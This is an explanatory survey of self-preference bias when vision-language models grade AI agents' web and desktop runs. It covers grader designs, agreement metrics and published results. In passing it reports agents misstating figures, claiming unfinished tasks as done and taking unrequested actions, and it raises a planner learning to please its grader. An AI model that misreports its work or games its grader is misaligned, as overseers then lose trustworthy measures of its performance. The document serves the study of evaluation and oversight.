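# Self-preference bias when a language model judges outputs from a related model

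## Judge models, agents and what makes them related

Language models are the text-producing programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers now use them for much of the evaluation of other models, and the judge often shares an origin with the model it judges. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the tendency to do the same for outputs from closely related models, such as another model from the same developer.

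### Why models judge other models

A judge is a model that assesses another model's output. Older automatic measures compared an answer's wording with a reference text, which works badly when a question has many good answers. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues proposed using a language model in place of the reference text. *Planner Matters!* (2026) recounts that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human annotators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

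An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by acting on a browser, computer, phone or set of tools. A grader is a judge that assesses an agent's work. Some tasks don't need a grader because a state check is enough. A state check is a program that inspects the environment after the run to check, for example, whether a file has its new name or an order is in the shop's database. But somebody has to write a state check for each task. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that such programs cover only a handful of curated tasks and cannot work on recorded runs whose environment no longer exists. Many everyday requests to agents also have no outcome that a program could look up.

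People can judge these runs, but slowly. *WebVoyager* (2024), which introduced an early web agent and its own set of test tasks, had human evaluators review every screenshot and action because most of the tasks had open-ended answers. The paper describes this method as accurate but hard to scale, so it also tried GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, as the judge. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours labelling 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes a run, counting three independent annotators per run and a review of the disputed cases. They also wanted about 100,000 labelled runs for training, which at that rate would take one person nearly forty years of full-time work. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) likewise attributes the move to model judges to the expense of human evaluation.

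### One task, from request to verdict

Suppose someone asks a web agent whether the central library is open this Sunday and, if so, until when. The agent's first screenshot shows a search engine. The agent writes that it should look up the opening hours, then types a query. The second screenshot shows a list of results, including one with the words "Sunday 12–5", and the agent clicks through to the library's site, where a cookie banner covers most of the page. The agent writes that the search result already gave the hours, stops, and answers "Yes, until 5 pm." The library is closed this Sunday for repairs, according to a notice further down the page, out of view.

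The record of this run, called its trajectory, contains the task and, for each step, a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action. The grader receives some or all of that record and returns a verdict of success or failure. Because the record includes screenshots, the grader is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input. This run failed, but a grader could easily pass it because the record contains a plausible source and a confident answer. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that unsupported claims in the agent's final answer were a primary reason why WebVoyager's automatic evaluator passed so many failed runs.

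Even without the notice about repairs, graders could disagree about whether a line in a list of search results is enough evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026) describes a very similar case, in which an agent answered a question about a city's alerts from search results. The human annotator and a GPT model accepted the answer, while a Qwen model (from Alibaba) and a Gemini model (from Google) required a visit to the city's own alerts page. Sun and colleagues gave their annotators a strict rule that an answer counts as a failure, even if it is correct, when the agent did not obtain or verify it in the environment. The human label therefore depends on the annotators' rule, and a grader that applies a different rule can disagree with the label without having misread anything.

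### What makes a grader and an agent related

A grader and an agent are related if they are the same model, if they belong to the same family, or if one learned from the other's outputs or verdicts. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines most of these relations for judges of text, and its definitions apply to agents with little change.

The same model can serve as both agent and judge, with one prompt telling it to act and another telling it to assess. The preferences that shape its writing then also affect its scoring. Models of the same family are different versions or sizes from one line, such as a large and a small GPT. Li and colleagues define a family as models with a common architecture and heavily overlapping training data, so they expect those models to have correlated preferences.

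Two models can be related because one was trained on the other's outputs, even if they come from different companies. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained small models from Mistral and Alibaba on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used those three large models as judges. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers is related to GPT-4o in this sense, although the two belong to different model families. The judge can also be the model that was trained on the agent's outputs.

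A judge's verdicts can pass on its preferences even when it wrote none of the training data. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a judge reads each practice run, and only the runs it marks as successful go into the training set. An agent trained on that set learns from the runs the judge accepted, including any it accepted by mistake. Judges can also be trained on other models' verdicts. Sun and colleagues trained two judges, called OS-Shepherd, on nearly 100,000 judgments from stronger VLMs. If OS-Shepherd later grades an agent that runs on one of those VLMs, the judge and the agent are related through those judgments.

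These ties can be hard to see from outside because, as Li and colleagues note, most developers do not disclose their training data. Calling two models "unrelated" therefore often means only that no connection between them is publicly known.

Models often judge output from related models, mainly because few models are good enough either to produce the output or to judge it. Li and colleagues found that the same leading models, especially GPT-4, both produced training data and judged the results in popular benchmarks. Similarly, Sun and colleagues collected runs from agents built on four model families (Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen) and tested 27 graders that included models from all four. On the hardest runs, only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were reasonably accurate as graders and balanced between strictness and leniency. Someone who wants a strong agent and a dependable grader will therefore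 choose both from the same few models.

Laboratories also have reasons to use their own models to assess their own models' work. For example, Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research is carried out by its model Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, chat messages and other documents of July 2026. Claude investigated how people had carried out the tasks and how far AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level of automation. By these ratings, Claude "leads" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. The ratings measure how much Claude did, not how well, but the rater and the rated model are still related. If Claude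 models rate Claude's share of a task higher than a person would, the 26% is too high. Checking this would require ratings from people or from unrelated models. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

### Measuring a grader against people

Researchers test how good a grader is by having people label a set of trajectories and comparing those labels with the grader's verdicts. For example, suppose people label 20 of 100 trajectories as successes and 80 as failures, and the grader passes 15 of the successes and 8 of the failures.

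| | Human label: success | Human label: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the run | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Grader fails the run | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of runs on which the grader and people agree, (15 + 72) / 100 or 87%. The false pass rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of truly failed runs that the grader marks as successes, 8 / 80 or 10%. The false fail rate is the share of truly successful runs that it marks as failures, 5 / 20 or 25%. Precision is the share of the runs it passes that truly succeeded, 15 / 23 or about 65%. More than a third of the runs this grader passes are failures, even though it passes only one failed run in ten, because there are four times as many failed runs as successful ones.

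Some papers report how often the judge is right instead of how often it is wrong. Sun and colleagues report success recall (100% minus the false fail rate) and fail recall (100% minus the false pass rate). Here, success recall is 75% and fail recall is 90%, so balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, is 82.5%.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what chance would produce. Its formula, as given in *Trace2Eval* (2026), is

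κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two sides handed out their verdicts independently, each at its own usual rate. In the example people pass 20% of runs and the grader passes 23%. By chance both would pass a run 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the time, and both would fail it 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6% of the time, so pₑ is 0.662. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

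None of these figures is enough alone. The next table sets the example beside three other imaginary graders of the same 100 runs.

| Grader | Successes passed (of 20) | Failures passed (of 80) | Agreement | Kappa | False pass rate | Precision | Success rate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 15 | 8 | 87% | 0.62 | 10% | 65% | 23% |
| A lenient grader | 20 | 13 | 87% | 0.67 | 16% | 61% | 33% |
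| A strict grader | 7 | 0 | 87% | 0.46 | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| A grader that fails every run | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The first three graders have the same agreement rate, but they would put the agent's success rate at 23%, 33% and 7%, when the true rate is 20%. Kappa detects the grader that fails everything, but it ranks the lenient grader first, even though that grader's estimate of the success rate, the figure most people want, is far off. The strict grader might be the best of the four for someone who keeps approved runs as training data, since every run it passes is good.

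Sun and colleagues assembled a hard subset in which about 70% of runs are failures. Their best grader was 69.7% accurate on it, about the same as a rule that fails every run. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that nobody has rigorously established what share of the errors made by current automatic evaluators for web agents are wrong passes and what share are wrong fails. It cites disagreement rates of 20 to 40% between these evaluators and people, while the leading agents may differ by only a few percentage points.

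Agreement and precision also depend on how often the agent succeeds, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. The example grader wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 25% of successes. If the agent succeeds half the time, precision rises to 88% and agreement falls to 82.5%. If it succeeds 4% of the time, precision drops to 24% and agreement rises to 89%.

How people choose the runs to label matters for the same reason. In *TeleGen* (2026), a paper on generating web applications, one annotator re-marked 30 runs that the automatic evaluator had passed and 30 that it had failed. The annotator agreed with 28 of the passes and 26 of the fails, which gives 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.80. Reweighting to the real mix of 493 passes and 154 fails gives 91.7% agreement. The same reweighting implies that the evaluator passed about 33 of the roughly 166 runs that truly failed, a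 false pass rate near 20%. That estimate rests on two wrong passes and could be far off, but a reader who saw only the 90% agreement would be unlikely to suspect a rate that high.

### The grader meets a relative

The sets used to validate a judge contain runs from particular agents. The human study in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used 100 trajectories, 20 from each of five agent set-ups built on Claude, GPT and Qwen models. Three experts labelled all 100 without seeing the judge's verdicts. For *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, annotators first labelled 128 runs of a single agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, and later added 32 runs each from agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Such a check gives a developer a table like the first one above, and the developer will normally then use the judge on agents that were not in it.

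Suppose the agents in the example table are unrelated to the grader, and the next agent comes from the grader's own family. It is as able as the others and succeeds in 20 of 100 runs. If the grader treats it like the others, it reports a success rate of 23%. If the grader still passes 15 of the successes but judges this agent's failures slightly more favorably, passing 16 of the 80 instead of 8, it reports 31%. On a leaderboard, the agent would then rank eight points above equally able competitors, with a human-validated agreement rate of 87% printed beside its score. Anyone who sets up such a grader or relies on its results has to ask whether the 87% still applies when grader and agent are related, and what a developer would have to measure to find out.

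## How a vision-language model grades an agent's work

A grader consists of a vision-language model and a program around it. The program selects parts of the trajectory, puts them into one or more prompts with the task and grading rules, and turns the model's reply into a verdict. Two graders that use the same model can therefore disagree, for instance if only one received the screenshot that shows whether the agent completed the task. The program also determines how much of the agent's own writing the model receives, which may matter more when the grading model is related to the agent's model.

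### The graders of 2024

In the WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-4V received the task, the screenshots and the agent's final answer in a single prompt and replied with success or failure. It did not receive the list of actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator used at most the last 30 screenshots by default. For the library question described earlier, it would have received all three screenshots and the answer "Yes, until 5 pm". This works for a short run, but in a long one the model has to find the decisive screenshot among dozens, in a prompt that also contains an answer that may be false.

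Pan and colleagues, in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), showed the model the agent's actions and only the last screenshot. This takes little compute and is enough when the result stays on the screen, as a changed setting does. It fails when the evidence appeared earlier, as in the library run, where the last screenshot shows mostly a cookie banner.

### WebJudge

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced WebJudge, a grader that selects screenshots by relevance. The model first reads only the task and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating for a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those that reach a threshold. In a final call, the model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

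WebJudge leaves out the agent's reasoning and final answer, partly because some agents don't supply them and partly because unsupported claims in final answers had misled the WebVoyager evaluator. But without the final answer, WebJudge can't check what the agent told the user unless that also appears among the actions, so a run can look successful even if the agent never reported what it found. One of the human annotators who worked for Rosset and colleagues describes a run in which the agent reached the right page of the New York transit authority, extracted the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, and never gave the user the list.

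WebJudge needs one call per screenshot plus two more, so long runs are expensive to grade. The same team therefore trained WebJudge-7B, a small Qwen model, to handle the screenshot step. They trained it on outputs from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 and a larger Qwen model. A grader that uses WebJudge-7B is therefore related to three model families, whichever model gives the final verdict.

### One task through the Universal Verifier

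Microsoft's Universal Verifier (Rosset et al., 2026) splits the grading much further. In the paper's example, an agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

The model first writes a rubric, a list of criteria, each worth some points. At this stage it has only the task, not the trajectory. The rubric for the face wash had three criteria: identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to but not beyond the "critical point", where the transaction would go through. The model then gives the run a preliminary score based only on the agent's text and actions.

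The model then fills in a relevance matrix, with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. It scores one screenshot against all criteria per call. Of the 14 screenshots in this run, the eighth and ninth scored 9 and 10 for identifying the product and almost nothing for the other criteria, while the last one scored 10 for the purchase. The program selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately, so that a long search for the product can't crowd out the evidence about the purchase. It breaks ties in favor of later screenshots because they are more likely to show the current state.

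The model now writes down what each screenshot shows about the criterion it was selected for, checks the rubric's assumptions against that evidence, and scores the run again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the model goes by the screenshot. The face-wash agent lost a point in this step because it had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

Rosset and colleagues score the agent's work twice, once without screenshots and once with them, because a model that sees the screenshots may fill in support for a claim that the agent made without any. A large difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. In another of their examples, an agent opened a research paper whose abstract reported an improvement of 2.8% and told the user the improvement was 6.2%, an error that a person skimming the run could easily miss.

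The verifier also penalises an agent for facts it should have looked up and didn't. One agent named the top hockey team in the Western Conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions. The agent in the library run never got past the cookie banner, so no screenshot contains the notice about repairs, but the run could still fail under the same rule.

The points add up to a process score between 0 and 1:

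r = Σ eᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion i and mᵢ is the maximum, and both sums include only the criteria that apply. Suppose the task is to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or to report that no such flight exists. In one run of such a task, the agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was 10/13, or 0.77, just under the 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues require for a pass when they need a yes-or-no verdict. If there had been no direct flight, the seat-price criterion would have been left out of both sums and the score would have been 9/9.

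Another call checks for side effects, which a rubric written in advance can't cover. For example, an agent asked only to compare shipping options for a car part added the part to the shopping cart. Side effects lower the process score in proportion to their seriousness and nearly always make the outcome a failure.

The model grades the outcome separately, as a success or failure, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process and outcome results differ mainly when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. For example, an agent that finds the right product, meets a login wall and reports it honestly gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. Finally, the model sorts any errors into 24 types and locates them in the run.

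A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls. Of these, 47 scored the screenshots for relevance, ten examined the selected ones, and eight did everything else.

### What each choice gains and loses

Sun and colleagues gave all their graders the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model to give scores of 1, 3 or 5 to agents that also ran on Qwen models.

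| Grader | Screenshots | Text from the agent | Criteria | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator | All, up to the last 30 | Final answer | None for the single task | Success or failure |
| WebJudge | Those above a relevance threshold | Actions | Key points of the task | Success or failure |
| Sun and colleagues | Last five | Reasoning and actions | General rules | Success or failure |
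| Wu and colleagues | All | Plans and final answer | General scale | 1, 3 or 5 |
| Universal Verifier | Most relevant for each criterion | Actions and final answer | Rubric for the task | Process score, and success or failure |

Showing the grader every screenshot from a run leaves nothing out, but it overloads the model. Showing only the last few misses whatever came before. Selecting screenshots by relevance avoids both problems, but a decisive screenshot with a low relevance score never reaches the final grading call. How much this matters in practice is unclear. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen, accuracy moved by two or three points with no trend. However, on OSWorld, an older set of desktop tasks with state checks, their graders' false pass rate rose from 20% to 37% once runs went past 16 steps. They attribute the rise to the last five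 screenshots, which often can't confirm that a long task is complete.

A binary verdict of success or failure is easy to compare with a human label or a state check, but it gives an agent that stopped one click short the same result as one that did nothing. Graded verdicts give credit for partial progress, which helps in training, but they can also lead the grader to reward things other than success. The top level of the scale that Wu and colleagues used requires a completed task, a logical path and a "strong understanding of the task". The middle level is for tasks that the agent only partly completed, so an agent that completes the task by a clumsy route fits neither level.

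Models are also worse at grading quality than at recognising success. Sun and colleagues asked their graders to rate how efficiently a successful agent had worked and how closely it had followed the user's intent. The best grader averaged 63.5% on a measure where giving every run the same rating earns 50%, and most graders gave nearly every run the top rating for following the intent. The Universal Verifier avoids part of this problem by scoring process separately from outcome, so an agent that works well but fails the task is still marked as having failed.

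A rubric makes a grader apply the same criteria to every run of a task, and a person can read it and object to its criteria. It can also contain requirements that weren't part of the task. One task was to find a concert in Nashville and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent failed with a score of 5 out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 under a corrected rubric.

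When a single call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, the model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent could meet. The final version therefore generates the rubric before the model is given the run. Results also depend on which model writes the rubric. On the 140 runs that Rosset and colleagues labelled themselves, the false pass rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was 15% with its own rubrics and 7% with rubrics by GPT-5.2, although the difference is only a few runs.

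Grading a run with a single model call takes little compute, but it leaves little to inspect when the verdict is wrong. With several calls, a developer can see whether the rubric, the selection or the final judgment was at fault, but a flawed rubric still affects every score that depends on it. Repeating the same step and taking the most common result, as Wu and colleagues do with three gradings of each run, reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent preference.

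### How much the agent's text moves the verdict

Sun and colleagues tested which inputs their graders depend on. They reran twelve of the graders on the same runs, changing one part of the input at a time, and recorded how much accuracy changed and what share of verdicts flipped.

| Change | Accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A different choice of final screenshots | Less than 0.5 points either way | 5–7% |
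| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | Down 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | Down 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Nothing removed, but the model's replies sampled at random | About the same | 6–9% |

The last row gives a sense of the noise and comes from a separate test on a subset of the graders. Changing the screenshots flipped no more verdicts than asking the same model again. Removing all of the agent's text flipped about three times as many. On web tasks, removing the text lowered accuracy by several times the average amount, because the words an agent typed earlier often can't be recovered from the last few screenshots. Sun and colleagues conclude that the text affects the verdict more than the screen does.

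The comparison is somewhat uneven because the reported changes to the images always left at least one screenshot in place, while the largest change to the text removed all of it. The loss of accuracy also means that the text is useful on balance, so graders that rely on it are often right to do so.

In the figures for reasoning alone, 11.6% of verdicts flipped, for a net loss of 1.8 points. Since a verdict has only two possible values, every flip makes it either right or wrong, so about 6.7% of verdicts became wrong and about 4.9% became right. Some of those corrections are noise, but others probably occurred because the agent's reasoning had led the grader to the wrong verdict.

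In one run, the task required the agent to run "git status" in a terminal. The command never appeared on the screen, yet graders accepted the agent's statement that it had finished, even though the prompt had warned them that the record might wrongly claim success. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common error of every grader in the study, and Sun and colleagues attribute it to this reliance on the agent's account. That is plausible, but the experiment removed the text of all steps together, so it can't isolate the effect of a confident closing statement. The averages also pool agents and graders of all families, so they show that an agent's text can change a verdict, but not whether it does so more when the grader is related to the agent.

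### Where a related agent's style could enter

*An Illusion of Progress?* describes self-preference as a known problem of judge models, but a "less pronounced" one for WebJudge because it mainly judges screenshots rather than text or images that a model produced. This claim is based on WebJudge's design rather than a measurement. A shop's product page does look the same whichever agent opened it, but WebJudge also reads the agent's actions, which include everything the agent typed. If the task was to write an email or fill in a document, the screenshot also contains the agent's prose.

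Self-preference bias can affect a grade most directly through the agent's written reasoning. Wu and colleagues' grader, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, read every plan written by the agent's planner, and "reasoning coherence" was one of its criteria. The planners were smaller Qwen models. If a grader rates plans as more coherent when they resemble its own writing, these agents had an advantage that another company's agent would lack. The same grader supplied the reward in training and then scored the results on two of the benchmarks. A planner could therefore have learned to write plans that this particular model scores highly, which would have raised its scores on those two benchmarks as well as its reward.

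When grading the final answer, a model can also favor a style or, less noticeably, accept details because they match its background knowledge. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators at first accepted a list of services at UPS pickup points that no screenshot showed, because they sounded like services that UPS normally offers. A grader that shares much of its training data with the agent also shares much of its background knowledge, including the errors, so it may accept as true a detail that the agent supplied from memory. The Universal Verifier's rule that screenshots outrank the agent's claims helps prevent this if the model applies it.

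A model that writes the rubric without seeing the run can't fit the criteria to what the agent did. This doesn't help if the same model is also the agent and overlooks the same requirement in both roles, because the agent skips the requirement and the rubric has no criterion for deducting points. WebJudge's key points can have the same problem.

A related grader may read an ambiguous task the way the agent did. Rosset and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user named Resy, and whether an answer about the location of the NeurIPS 2025 conference may omit its second venue in Mexico City. They settle such questions with a general rule that the user's main intention counts. Their face-wash task is also ambiguous. The user asked the agent to buy the product, but the rubric required it to stop before completing the purchase. An agent that stops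 there satisfies the rubric, but some users would say it hadn't done what they asked.

When no written rule covers a case, the grader relies on its own interpretation of the task, and a related agent is more likely to have interpreted it the same way. The overlap is greater in Wu and colleagues' set-up, because the model that graded the runs had also proposed the training tasks, which people then checked. Hiding the agent's reasoning and final answer would not remove this agreement, because it doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

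## What studies of agreement with humans have measured

WebVoyager reported the first widely cited figure for how often a model grading an agent agrees with humans. GPT-4V and human annotators reached the same verdict on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70, which is about how well the annotators agreed with each other. The agent also ran on GPT-4V, so the grader and the agent were the same model.

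Later tests of the same evaluator on other agents' runs found much lower agreement with humans. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports 73.9% with GPT-4o as the grading model and 78.7% with o4-mini. Rosset and colleagues measured 67% on one set of runs and 48% on another. The evaluator's design stayed the same, but the tasks, agents, grading model and annotators' rules for success all changed, and each can affect the agreement rate.

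### How to read an agreement figure

Any agreement rate should first be compared with that of a rule that marks every run as a failure. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, people judged that Browser Use, an open-source web agent, had succeeded on 30.0% of tasks, so this rule would have matched their judgments 70.0% of the time. With GPT-4o as the grading model, WebVoyager's evaluator reached 71.3% agreement on these runs and AgentTrek's evaluator reached 63.3%. WebJudge reached 81.4%.

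Many papers print the agreement rate next to two success rates, one according to people and one according to the grader, without giving any error rates. The error rates follow from these three numbers. Let a be the agreement rate, h the success rate according to people and s the success rate according to the grader. Wrong passes and wrong fails together make up all the disagreement, 1 − a, and the difference between them is s − h. As shares of all runs, they are therefore

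wrong passes = ((1 − a) + (s − h)) / 2

wrong fails = ((1 − a) − (s − h)) / 2

Dividing the first by 1 − h gives the false pass rate, and dividing the second by h gives the false fail rate.

SeeAct, a web agent from early 2024, succeeded on 30.7% of tasks according to people and on 39.8% according to WebJudge with GPT-4o. The two agreed on 86.7% of runs. These figures imply that WebJudge wrongly passed 11.2% of all runs and wrongly failed 2.1%. It therefore passed 16% of the runs that people judged to be failures, and failed 7% of the runs they judged to be successes. The agreement rate doesn't show that more than four-fifths of WebJudge's errors favored the agent.

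Measured agreement also depends on how hard the runs were to grade. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, warn that weak agents and faulty test environments produce runs that have obviously failed, such as long loops of the same action or a series of "page not found" errors. A grader tested on many of these will look more accurate than it would on a capable agent's work. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 runs labelled by experts, contains 707 runs in which the agent used up its allotted steps. According to Rosset and colleagues, people had labelled 94% of those 707 as failures, so marking every run that reached the step limit as a failure would have matched nearly all of their labels.

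Two groups of careful people can label the same run differently. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled as successes and rejected 8 of them. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had opened one with a phone screenshot. Rosset and colleagues call the 8 out of 30 a false positive rate of about 27%, but this report uses that term differently. Their figure is the share of accepted runs that should have been labelled failures, and it doesn't show what share of all failures the first annotators accepted.

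### The main results side by side

The next table lists the larger studies. "Calc." marks figures calculated with the formulas above or from the published agreement and success rates.

| Grader | Agents graded | Relation | Labelled runs | Source of the labels | Agreement | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator (GPT-4V) | WebVoyager's agent (GPT-4V) | Same model | 300 | Human review of whole runs | 85.3%, kappa 0.70 | – |
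| WebJudge (GPT-4o) | Six web agents | Same model for three, same company for one, other company for two | About 1,800 | Two annotators, a third for disputes | 83.6%, kappa 0.57–0.71 (calc.) | 14–37% (calc.) |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | The same six | Same company for four, other company for two | About 1,800 | The same | 85.7%, kappa 0.65–0.74 (calc.) | 5–17% (calc.) |
| Judges first tested on AgentRewardBench | Agents on Claude, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen | Mixed | 1,302 | Experts | Precision of 70% at most | – |
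| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSReward | Agents on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen | Same family for some | 1,019 | Three annotators, senior reviewers for disputes | 89.7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSReward's Hard subset | The same | Same family for some | 284 | The same, plus another review | 69.7% | 30% |
| GPT-4o on OSReward | The same | Other companies | 1,019 | As for the full set | 81.0% | 31% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | Fara-7B | Other company | 140 | In-house experts | 81%, kappa 0.64 | 1% |
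| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | Fara-7B | Other company | 106 | Two outside annotators, after seeing the verdict | 88%, kappa 0.58 | 8% |
| Models from more than 13 families | Several agents | Includes unrelated models | Thousands | Corrected test scripts | – | Up to about 50% |

AgentRewardBench found that no judge model exceeded 70% precision, but *An Illusion of Progress?* soon reported that WebJudge reached 73.7% on the same runs with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. The o4-mini version was so strict, however, that it missed many successes. On the tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, people put the success rate of an agent running on Claude 3.7 at 55.1%, while the o4-mini version put it at 33.3%.

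### WebJudge, agent by agent

*An Illusion of Progress?* reports results for each agent separately, which makes it unusually informative. Six agents attempted 300 tasks on live websites. At least two annotators labelled each run based on the task, the actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use ran on the same version of GPT-4o as one of the two model graders. Operator, like the models behind both graders, came from OpenAI, and the two Claude agents came from Anthropic.

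| Agent | Success (people) | GPT-4o: agreement | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: false pass rate (calc.) | o4-mini: agreement | o4-mini: success | o4-mini: false pass rate (calc.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 86.7% | 39.8% | 16% | 85.3% | 30.0% | 10% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 86.0% | 34.7% | 14% | 86.3% | 27.0% | 9% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 81.4% | 40.1% | 20% | 89.3% | 26.0% | 5% |
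| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 86.3% | 35.8% | 14% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 6% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 79.1% | 59.7% | 28% | 82.3% | 47.3% | 10% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 81.8% | 71.8% | 37% | 83.7% | 58.3% | 17% |

The agreement rates show no sign of favoritism, since GPT-4o agreed with people on 81 to 87% of runs by the agents that shared its model and on 79 to 86% of runs by the Claude agents. However, GPT-4o overstated the success rates of the four OpenAI-based agents by 9.1 points on average and those of the two Claude agents by 5.1. The stricter o4-mini understated the success rates of the OpenAI-based agents by 2.2 points and those of the Claude agents by 7.0. Relative to the human labels, both graders were therefore four to five points more generous to the OpenAI-based agents.

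Family preference would produce this pattern, but so could several other factors. There were only two Claude agents, and the weaker one, Claude Computer Use 3.5, had about the same false pass rates as the three GPT-4o agents of similar ability. Most of the difference in false pass rates comes from comparing Claude Computer Use 3.7 with Operator. Operator's runs were much longer, often with more than 100 screenshots, and long runs are harder to grade. Each of these two agents also failed fewer than 135 tasks, so chance alone could explain a gap of seven to nine points in the false pass rate.

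In AgentRewardBench, by contrast, GPT-4o overstated the success of its own agent less than that of some others. It judged agents that ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. In this test it read the accessibility tree, a text description of a page's elements that browsers provide for screen readers. On the WebArena tasks, it overstated the success of the GPT-4o agent by 7.7 points, the Claude agent by 9.0 and the Qwen agent by 19.3. On VisualWebArena, a related set in which images matter more, it overstated the GPT-4o agent's success by 11.9 points and the Qwen agent's by 13.1. The Qwen agent failed more often, which gave the judge more failures to pass by mistake, but on WebArena this explains only a small part of the gap. If GPT-4o favored its own runs, other influences were stronger.

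### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to test their Universal Verifier against people and against the two older graders. All of the benchmark's runs come from one agent, Microsoft's Fara-7B. In the first part, in-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks. The second part has 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, the 300-task set from *An Illusion of Progress?*. Two outside annotators from the company Browserbase labelled each of these runs, and a third broke ties. The annotators first practised on ten runs with known answers.

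The annotators judged process and outcome separately, and the table gives the results for outcome.

| Grader | 140 runs: agreement | Kappa | False pass rate | False fail rate | 106 runs: agreement | Kappa | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-4o | 67% | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 48% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 70% | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 74% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
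| WebJudge, o4-mini | 72% | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 64% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 74% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 88% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

WebJudge agreed with humans much less on the 106 runs than in the first paper, even though the tasks come from the benchmark it was built for and both studies used o4-mini as the grading model. Agreement fell from 85.7% to 64%, and kappa fell from between 0.65 and 0.74 to 0.26. The false pass rate rose from at most 17% to 40%.

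The drop probably reflects partly the new agent and partly the new labels. WebJudge does not consider the agent's final answer, and the annotators in *An Illusion of Progress?* also labelled the runs without it, whereas Rosset and colleagues fail a run for a false or missing answer. WebJudge's criteria therefore differ somewhat from those behind the new labels.

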